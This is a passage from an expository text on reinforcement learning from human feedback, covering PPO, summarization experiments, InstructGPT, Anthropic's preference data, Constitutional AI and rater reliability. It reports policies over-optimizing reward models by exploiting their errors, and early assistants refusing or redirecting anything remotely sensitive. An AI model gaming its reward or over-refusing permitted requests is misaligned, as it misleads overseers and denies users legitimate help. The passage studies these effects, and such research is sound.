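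Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it, mostly because of a very low score on one task. Replacing the clip with a penalty on each update's KL divergence gave 0.74 at best. That penalty compares the new policy with the one that generated the current batch, whereas the penalty in RLHF compares it with the original supervised model. The clip alone would let a policy drift any distance from that model over many small updates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the RLHF penalty a "trust region", although the term usually refers to a limit on a single update.

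The method required a lot of compute. The policy, reference policy, reward model and value network were all the same size, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

### How good the summaries were

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, 45 percent of its summaries got the top score, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size. Only 23 percent of the Reddit authors' summaries got the top score, so they were not an especially demanding standard.

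Some of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from the model and the relative length of the two summaries, then used it to estimate their preferences at equal length. The preference for the trained models fell by about 5 points, to about 65 percent for the larger one. Length explained about a third of the larger model's lead over the supervised model.

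Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours. In a fairer test, people would have spent a similar amount of time writing careful summaries for the supervised model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive. Their results therefore show that training on comparisons worked better than imitating Reddit users, but not whether it would also beat imitating skilled writers.

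The models also summarized news articles without any training on news. Raters gave the larger model an average of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for its supervised counterpart. A model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.4, but its summaries were much longer.

On news articles, copying the first three sentences scored 6.23, the highest score in the comparison, while the official human summaries scored 5.54. Raters in 2019 had also preferred copying, which had looked like poor judgement. The researchers reread 143 of the new judgements. In the 20 cases where raters had most strongly favoured copying, the official summary had usually left out a key point or included facts that weren't in the article. These summaries came from the websites' "highlights", which were written for readers who had seen the headline. The 2019 raters may therefore have been partly right about news.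 On Reddit, copying did poorly with the better-trained raters, so the earlier preference for it there still looks like poor judgement.

### Optimizing the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties, using an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and had raters compare the resulting summaries with the human ones. As the penalty weakened, quality rose at first, then fell while the reward model predicted further gains. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Leo Gao and colleagues later fitted formulas to curves of this kind.

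The most extreme policy was about 250 nats from the supervised model. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the average was more than 5 nats per token, making a typical token nearly 200 times more probable than under the supervised model. For a post about a broken fridge, the policy wrote "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended with "pls halp". It used the same stock phrases for nearly all the other posts, though its summaries usually kept the gist.

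It is hard to know in advance how far to optimize, because small changes in $\beta$ have large effects. With the same reward model, a coefficient of 0.10 left the policy 3.8 nats from its starting point, 0.07 left it at 9.4 and 0.05 at 19. Huang and colleagues also used 0.05, a standard setting, but two runs of their smallest model drifted to about 50 and 85 nats and wrote summaries without spaces between words. Those runs earned a *higher* reward than the others even after the KL penalty was subtracted, so PPO had successfully optimized its objective. Yet GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 percent of the time, compared with nearly 80 percent for the best run of the largest model.

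New labels can correct a reward model, but they become less informative as the policy improves. Two raters agreed about 71 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger supervised model, but only about 60 percent of the time on pairs from the trained policy, where the differences were presumably subtler.

### PPO for language models since then

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) still calls PPO the de facto standard for RLHF, but says that its value network takes up memory and makes training unstable. Many developers have dropped the value network and instead compare several responses to the same prompt. The 2025 paper also ran PPO without the KL penalty, while *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) kept both the penalty and the value network.

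Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that the problem is how people have used value networks. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, with an automatic check as the reward. A sound method should reach nearly 100 percent accuracy, but standard PPO improved for a while and then collapsed.

They trace this first to the clip, which lets a token's probability rise by 0.08 if it starts at 0.40 but by only 0.0002 if it starts at 0.001. Limiting the change in probability instead of the ratio stopped the collapse, provided that $\lambda$ was 1. For lower values, they also had to fix the value network, which had been predicting rewards outside the possible range of 0 to 1. They bounded its output. They also trained it on the rewards that responses received, because the usual target for $\lambda < 1$ is partly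 made up of the network's own earlier predictions.

Many implementations also rescale the advantages in every batch to a standard spread. Once the policy has learned nearly everything, the remaining advantages are mostly noise, and rescaling amplifies that noise into large updates. Qi and colleagues removed the rescaling.

Longer responses are another reason the old recipe stopped working. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the last $\delta$ in a 48-token summary has a weight of about 9 percent in the first token's advantage. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the weight is practically zero, and the early tokens learn only from the value network's guesses. Qi and colleagues adopted a rule from earlier work that adjusts $\lambda$ to the response's length $L$:

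$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}$$

With their $\alpha = 0.4$, a 48-token summary gets a $\lambda$ of 0.948, almost exactly the value Stiennon and colleagues used. A 24,000-token answer gets 0.9999.

With these changes, training with one response per prompt matched or outperformed a method that used 16 responses per prompt and no value network, on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Most of the tests used mathematics problems with checkable answers, so the results may not carry over to rewards learned from people's preferences.

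Needing only one response is an advantage when a model works as an agent, because some attempts take far longer than others and a group is not complete until its slowest attempt finishes. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this argument and, like Qi and colleagues, uses a value network. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, use one response and no value network, with the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline. Their training stayed stable for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model.

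## InstructGPT and training a model to follow instructions

The policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained could only summarize. GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do many tasks, but it often failed to do the one a user asked for. It had learned to continue text from the web, where an instruction often appears alongside similar instructions. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments. Given a recipe and a request for a shopping list, it continued the recipe with the oven temperature.

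OpenAI applied the three-stage method from its summarization work to whatever prompts its customers submitted, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The models came in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

### Where the prompts came from

The project needed instructions to train on, but customers rarely sent any to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly. Raters therefore wrote the first prompts themselves. Some were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had described when applying for access. A model trained on demonstrations for these prompts entered beta testing in early 2021 on OpenAI's API, through which outside developers use its models. Most of the later prompts came from customers who tried this model on a web page, the Playground. OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they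 typed.

| Dataset | What raters supplied | Prompts by raters | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | An example response | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings | An order of 4 to 9 responses | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 |

These figures cover only the training prompts. The first figure overstates how many instructions the raters wrote, because Ouyang and colleagues often made several training examples from one instruction by varying its worked examples. In the ranking data, about 46 percent of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text of some kind, 12 percent were open questions, 11 percent asked for ideas and 4 percent asked for summaries, which were the only task in the earlier project. Over 96 percent of the data was in English.

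### The raters and their instructions

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses. Candidates took a screening test that measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better, and how well they answered delicate prompts. Nineteen of the contractors later answered an anonymous survey. About three-quarters of these respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American at 17 percent.

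The instructions called for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, but the order of priority changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, so the reward model learned that priority, but they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave practical tips. Ouyang and colleagues left refusals for later work, partly because the right amount of caution depends on the product and a model might learn to refuse harmless requests too.

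### Ranking four to nine responses at once

Ziegler and colleagues had asked raters to pick the best of four outputs, which gives a preference for only three pairs, the winner against each of the others. InstructGPT's raters ranked all the responses, with ties allowed. A ranking of $K$ responses covers every pair, or $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which the researchers dropped. A ranking also can't record a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate comparisons would have revealed.

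Comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily, because each of nine responses appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model met the same response up to eight times in a single pass, and it overfitted. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch, where they contribute to a single update. For one prompt $x$, the loss is

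$$\mathrm{loss}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over every pair. Training then averages over the 64 prompts in a batch.

Suppose a rater ranks four responses A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 1.5 and 0, so it puts B and C in the wrong order.

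| Pair | Score difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.31 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| A over D | 2 | 0.13 |
| B over C | −0.5 | 0.97 |
| B over D | 1 | 0.31 |
| C over D | 1.5 | 0.20 |

The average is 0.40, and the misordered pair accounts for two-fifths of it. Losing to A pushes B's score down, while beating C and D pushes it up. The update applies the net effect, which here is upward, instead of three separate corrections.

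Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight. Without this division, a prompt with nine responses would count about six times as much as one with four. Batching by prompt also saves computation, since nine responses take nine passes through the reward model, while scoring the 36 pairs separately would take 72.

Ouyang and colleagues used one reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies of all three sizes, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model took a lot of compute and could be unstable. To test whether reward models learned only the preferences of the particular raters they were trained on, they split the raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4 percent of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6 percent for those left out. Two raters agreed about 73 percent of the time, so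 the models predicted a rater's choice almost as well as another rater's choice did.

### The performance cost and the pretraining remedy

Training with PPO against this reward model made the policy worse at several standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an *alignment tax* and worry that developers will avoid methods with a high one. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

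| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy, which was to keep training on GPT-3's original data at the same time. The objective becomes

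$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \Big] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[ \log \pi_\theta(z) \big]$$

The first part is the usual reward minus the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$. The second part rewards the policy for giving a high probability to $z$, a passage from the pretraining data, which is ordinary next-token prediction. The weight $\kappa$ was 27.8. (The paper writes it as $\gamma$, but it is not a discount factor.) At each step, training added the gradients of the two parts. It used eight pretraining passages for every response the policy generated, which doubled the training time. Even so, the largest run took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

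Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler solution, a stronger KL penalty. On the smallest model, they raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times the usual value, with GPT-3 itself as the reference policy. The reward dropped sharply, and the test scores still didn't fully recover. A likely reason is that training measures the penalty only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect skills that those prompts rarely use.

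Mixing in pretraining data only partly fixed the problem. With no worked examples in the prompt, the mixed model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. The model trained only on demonstrations scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the lower score. Pretraining data can also bring back unwanted behavior that fine-tuning had reduced.

### What improved and what did not

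In the best-known result, raters preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers whose data had not gone into training. They preferred the smaller model even when GPT-3 received a prefix with examples that put it into an instruction-following mode. GPT-3 still scored higher on HellaSwag without examples, with 78 percent right against 55 percent, so the raters' preference doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more.

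When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time (±3 points), and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71 percent of the time (±4). InstructGPT also won about 73 percent of comparisons against the model trained only on demonstrations, so training on the rankings improved the model a good deal beyond what imitation had achieved. The results hardly changed on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which suggests that InstructGPT's lead did not depend on using prompts meant for it.

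Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and the T0 model 79 percent. Academic collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18 percent of customers' requests.

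A second group of raters, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group. This shows that the model had not merely learned the quirks of the first group's 40 members. It is weaker evidence of what the public would prefer, because the new raters came from the same two suppliers.

On tasks that required using only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The evidence on general truthfulness is less clear. The paper's introduction reports that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The results section describes the improvement, as judged by people, as small but significant, and the acknowledgements thank two researchers for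 pointing out that the automatic scores had exaggerated the gains. The smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when instructed to be respectful, in which case it produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs. Without such an instruction, the two models were about equally toxic. When instructed to be offensive, InstructGPT also followed that instruction and was much more toxic than GPT-3, with an average score of 0.40 against 0.29.

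InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias, and it did worse when instructed to be respectful. The tests compared the probabilities the model gave to paired sentences, such as one in which a mechanic is "he" and one in which the mechanic is "she", and counted equal probabilities as unbiased.

InstructGPT also made simple mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories instead of rejecting the premise. It hedged when asked what a fast cannonball would do to a pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

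### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues name the people whose preferences shaped the model, and do not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. These people include the raters and the researchers themselves, who wrote the raters' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. Customers also had an influence because they chose the prompts, and their interests may differ from those of their own users. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible. Most customers had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards people connected to the company.

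They add that none of these groups is necessarily the right source of preferences, and that no model can suit everyone at once. Disagreement would also have been hard to study with their data, because most comparisons had only one rater, to save money. They raise the possibility of training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, although someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

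The win rates are also a limited measure of whether InstructGPT gave customers what they wanted, because the raters had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customer meant. A high win rate means that InstructGPT matched the raters' reading of a request, under the researchers' instructions, but it may not have satisfied the person who made the request.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

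OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API after more than a year of beta testing, and described this as the first use of its alignment research in a product. But it did not use reinforcement learning to train all of its instruction-following models. The company later disclosed that it had trained text-davinci-002 only with supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations and on model responses that raters had scored 7 out of 7, and text-davinci-003 with PPO.

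The announcement of ChatGPT by OpenAI (2022) describes the same method with changes to the data. OpenAI started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could use suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, rewritten as dialogue. For the rankings, it took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times. The announcement gives no dataset sizes.

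OpenAI attributes ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough. It also explains why confident errors were hard to remove. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned rather than on what the demonstrator knows. If a trainer writes down a fact that the model never learned, imitation teaches the model to state things it has no basis for.

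### Longer recipes

Lambert treats InstructGPT as the first of several standard recipes, which have since grown in both data and number of stages.

| Recipe | Stages |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 demonstrations; rankings for 33,000 prompts; reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million instruction examples; about 1 million preference pairs; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts |
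| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Over 100,000 reasoning examples; large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; fine-tuning on about 800,000 selected responses; reinforcement learning with both verifiable and preference rewards |
| Specialist recipes (2026) | Shared fine-tuning; separate training of a specialist model for each domain; distillation of the specialists into one model |

The supervised stage has grown from about 13,000 examples in InstructGPT to a million in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of Tülu 3's examples came from other language models, whereas InstructGPT's raters wrote theirs by hand. Human preferences have also become less central. They supplied the whole reward for InstructGPT, but DeepSeek-R1's training uses a preference reward model only in the last stage, alongside automatic checks.

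In the specialist recipes, the final model writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each token. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 combined nine specialists, while Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 each combined more than ten. Developers have not settled on one sequence of training stages, and GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

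## Anthropic's first assistant and the collection of preference data

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected data for its first assistant, a language model with 52 billion parameters. Raters wrote their own messages on any topic, whereas InstructGPT's raters judged responses to other people's prompts. After sending a message, a rater chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons.

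Raters marked each choice on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight points and no tie. They were told to pick a button near the middle when the replies were about equally good, and Bai and colleagues threw out every comparison with the weakest preference. They reduced the rest to a binary label, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. Usually only one person saw a given pair, so discarding the strength of that person's preference removed the only direct evidence of how much better one reply was than the other.

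### Raters chosen for their writing

Roughly 20 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, produced about 80 percent of the early data. Bai and colleagues kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, because they expected good writers to also be good judges. They hired other workers through Upwork. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

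On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters only about 63 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent in OpenAI's summarization project. The largest reward model was trained on the raters' choices but agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, probably because training on many people's choices averages out some of their mistakes. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

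When raters reviewed each other's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Low agreement therefore didn't always mean careless work, and dismissing raters for it could have removed some of the best conversations. Raters also made clear errors, often preferring replies with links that didn't work even though the instructions warned that the model had no internet access and often invented web addresses.

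### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic collected two kinds of comparisons. For helpfulness, raters asked for advice or help with a task and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model, for example into helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the other reply as the preferred one.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
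|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several samples (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a refusal usually wins in the harmlessness data and loses in the helpfulness data. Reward models trained on both kinds learned when to favour refusing and when to favour helping, and larger models were better at this.

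Policies were harder to balance. Early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognize a harmful request, whereas being helpful takes skill. They wanted an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, which they call "hostage negotiation". But their data contained few examples of this because each conversation had continued from the worse reply. The conversations got steadily worse, and the later comparisons were between two bad replies.

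Anthropic's researchers partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to let raters choose the better reply. In early trials of that approach, however, raters sometimes got confused when they had to provoke the model and then pick its least harmful reply.

### Fresh comparisons from better models

To test how far they could trust a reward model, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored its replies with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model. The policy's replies had become better than most of those in the data, so the reward models had seen few examples of similar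 quality.

Anthropic retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week for about five weeks, and had raters talk to the newest policies. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, so the team offered raters several versions of the policy at once.

A controlled test compared two policies that each used about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the same settings. One used only replies from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sources. Raters clearly preferred the second policy, so more data alone didn't explain the improvement. But some of it may have come from better labels, because the pool of raters changed during the project and probably improved. The final reward model was also less accurate on the newer comparisons, predicting 74 percent correctly for replies from the initial model, 70 percent for the best-of-several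 replies and 67 percent for replies from the RLHF models.

### What different kinds of feedback convey

Raters hired through Upwork could also edit a reply, and Anthropic then recorded the edited version as better than the original. Fewer than 10 percent of the comparisons from the weekly phase came from edits. Editing is one of several alternatives to simply choosing the better reply.

| Feedback | What it conveys | Main cost or weakness |
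|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two responses is better | The rater reads both; says nothing about whether either is good |
| Ranking | An order of several responses | More reading and harder judgements |
| Absolute rating | How good one response is | Quick, but people use scales differently and top scores bunch together |
| Thumbs up or down | Whether one response is acceptable | One click, very little detail |
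| Edit | A better version, and where the original fell short | Takes time and writing skill |
| Demonstration | A complete example | Slow, and limited by the writer's ability |
| Automatic check | Which response meets a testable requirement | Nearly free, but only where a program can check |

In Lambert's example of the last kind, a developer asks a model to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase, then asks again without that restriction, and records the lowercase answer as the preferred response to the restricted prompt. In narrow domains like this, automatic pairs can work better than judgements of quality. Lambert adds that raters can also write critiques or mark individual words as good or bad, but developers rarely use these richer forms because they are harder to collect.

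### Ratings or comparisons

In practice, most developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as additional information. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, find that most published studies favour comparisons, and know of only one that argues the opposite. Ratings are quick to give, but they can't show which item is best when many have the maximum score. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a public website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, also favours comparisons, because it is difficult to get a large crowd to apply the same grading standard. The site also has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad", and the second lets users report that neither answer was good, which a forced choice would hide.

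Older survey research found a smaller difference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a 1985 study in which ranking and rating measured overall preference about equally well but captured different aspects of it. A 2000 study found that forced rankings separated the options more clearly and produced fewer extreme scores.

Fageot and colleagues propose using both. They treat a rating as a comparison between an item and an imaginary one of middling quality. In the simplest case, with only thumbs up or down,

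$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma(r - \theta_0)$$

where $r$ is the item's score and $\theta_0$ is a threshold that the model learns from the data. Ratings and comparisons then inform the same set of scores. In principle, a shared threshold could also fix the constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave free for each prompt, but only if raters hold a poem and a tax question to the same standard.

In simulations with a fixed budget and no human participants, combining ratings with comparisons beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most. Ratings cheaply separated good items from bad ones, and comparisons then ordered the best ones. The result depends on the cost of each form of feedback.

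### Choosing which pairs to ask about

In the robot and Atari experiments, choosing comparisons by the reward models' disagreement had mixed results. The evidence for language models is also mixed, and researchers disagree about which pairs should be useful. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for near-ties, because their outcome is the most uncertain. This is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the information one answer provides about a score gap $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta)\,(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, which is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.045 for a gap of 3.

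Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found the opposite when they used the data to train models. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 open models, chose two of the responses by various rules, and had an AI judge pick the better one. The table shows how much the resulting data improved a fine-tuned model's average score on four benchmarks and a reward model's score on a fifth. All scores run from 0 to 1.

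| How the rule chose two responses | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two that both seemed likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be good, one likely to be bad | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest gap that seemed plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always a large model against a tiny one | +0.137 | +0.100 |

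Between 5,000 and 10,000 pairs with a large predicted gap trained a better policy than 60,000 random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that pairs with a clear difference give a less noisy training signal than pairs of two strong responses. Their method reduces the number of labels needed but not the computation, because it requires generating 30 responses to every prompt.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) also looked for large predicted gaps, after first picking the prompts on which the policy was least certain. They found no consistent advantage over random pairs, even though each cycle took about 20 times as long. The two results may be compatible. Oh and colleagues drew both responses from the policy they were training, so the gaps were probably small whichever pair they picked, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model with a weak one.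 Selection did help Oh and colleagues' most fragile model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. They tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, and used AI judges throughout.

### Feedback from a model

AI judges have become common because they are much cheaper than people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version. Anthropic replaced human harmlessness labels with AI judgments based on about ten written principles, the "constitution", and kept human labels for helpfulness.

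The method has two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk. The program can repeat the critique and rewrite several times, each time with a randomly chosen principle. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a model on the final answers, without the critiques.

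In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each provocative prompt. A language model then chooses, in a multiple-choice format, the response that better satisfies a principle. A single reward model is trained on these choices and the human helpfulness data, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. On a test of 438 comparisons, large models chose more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning first.

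A list of ten principles is also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, and a developer can change it without hiring raters again. Anthropic's researchers admit they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automating these judgements could make them harder to see.

Raters preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on human harmlessness labels. This doesn't show that the AI's labels were better, because the raters' instructions had also changed. Raters in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies, while raters in this evaluation were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies.

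*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly and found that they led to comparable performance on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. Training with AI labels improved on supervised fine-tuning even when the model that produced them was the same as the initial policy. Using a language model's scores directly as the reward worked better than training a reward model on its choices.

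*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. Averaging many judgements reduces noise but not bias. If 11 people each pick the better response 70 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92 percent of the time. A judge that always favours the longer response will give the same answer however often it is asked. Results also depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Oh and colleagues used a weak judge, policies often won over 90 percent of comparisons with their starting model according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points.

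### Open datasets and private contracts

Anthropic released its comparisons as HH-RLHF, a dataset of over 160,000 pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* calls it the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with human labels. UltraFeedback, also widely used, has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, but GPT-4 rated the responses. Lambert considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of open human data published with its collection methods. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adds human-labelled comparisons across a range of tasks and languages to the series.

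Much less is public about the data that companies buy, and contracts often prevent them from releasing it. Lambert puts a typical contract at about \$500,000, spread over several batches. Buyers often discard much of the first batches while they work out what they want. Vendors have limited capacity and favour well-known customers with large budgets. The detailed instructions for raters normally stay private too. OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. Outsiders therefore usually can't check whether raters followed the instructions or whether the trained model's behaviour matches them.

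### What else the labels measure

Labels can reflect more than quality. Length swayed raters in the summarization project and in ChatGPT's training, and a confident style can have the same effect. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on two human-written replies to a question about US presidential elections. In one, the writer admitted ignorance. The other gave a detailed explanation but put the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the second reply much higher, though they may have been less reliable here than usual because they had trained only on text from language models.

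Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people's choices can also depend on the order in which they see the options. Random placement largely deals with this, because a habit of picking the left-hand response then adds noise without favouring any kind of answer. The effect of fatigue is harder to remove, since a tired rater may consistently choose whatever is easiest to read. Mechanical Turk paid Anthropic's raters per task, which gave them a reason to hurry, but Bai and colleagues did not measure whether this affected the raters' choices. A rater might also save time by asking a chatbot which response is better. The dataset would then contain AI labels that its buyer believes are human, and these would probably be consistent enough to look reliable.

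### Whether raters have preferences to report

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters, like people in earlier surveys and experiments, often have no preference or make one up on the spot, especially when a question concerns values. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. Other experiments found that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the second a higher score.

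Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. They looked for cases where the same person had judged very similar material twice, and counted a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The scores were inconsistent in 20 percent of the pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, and in 36 percent of those in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

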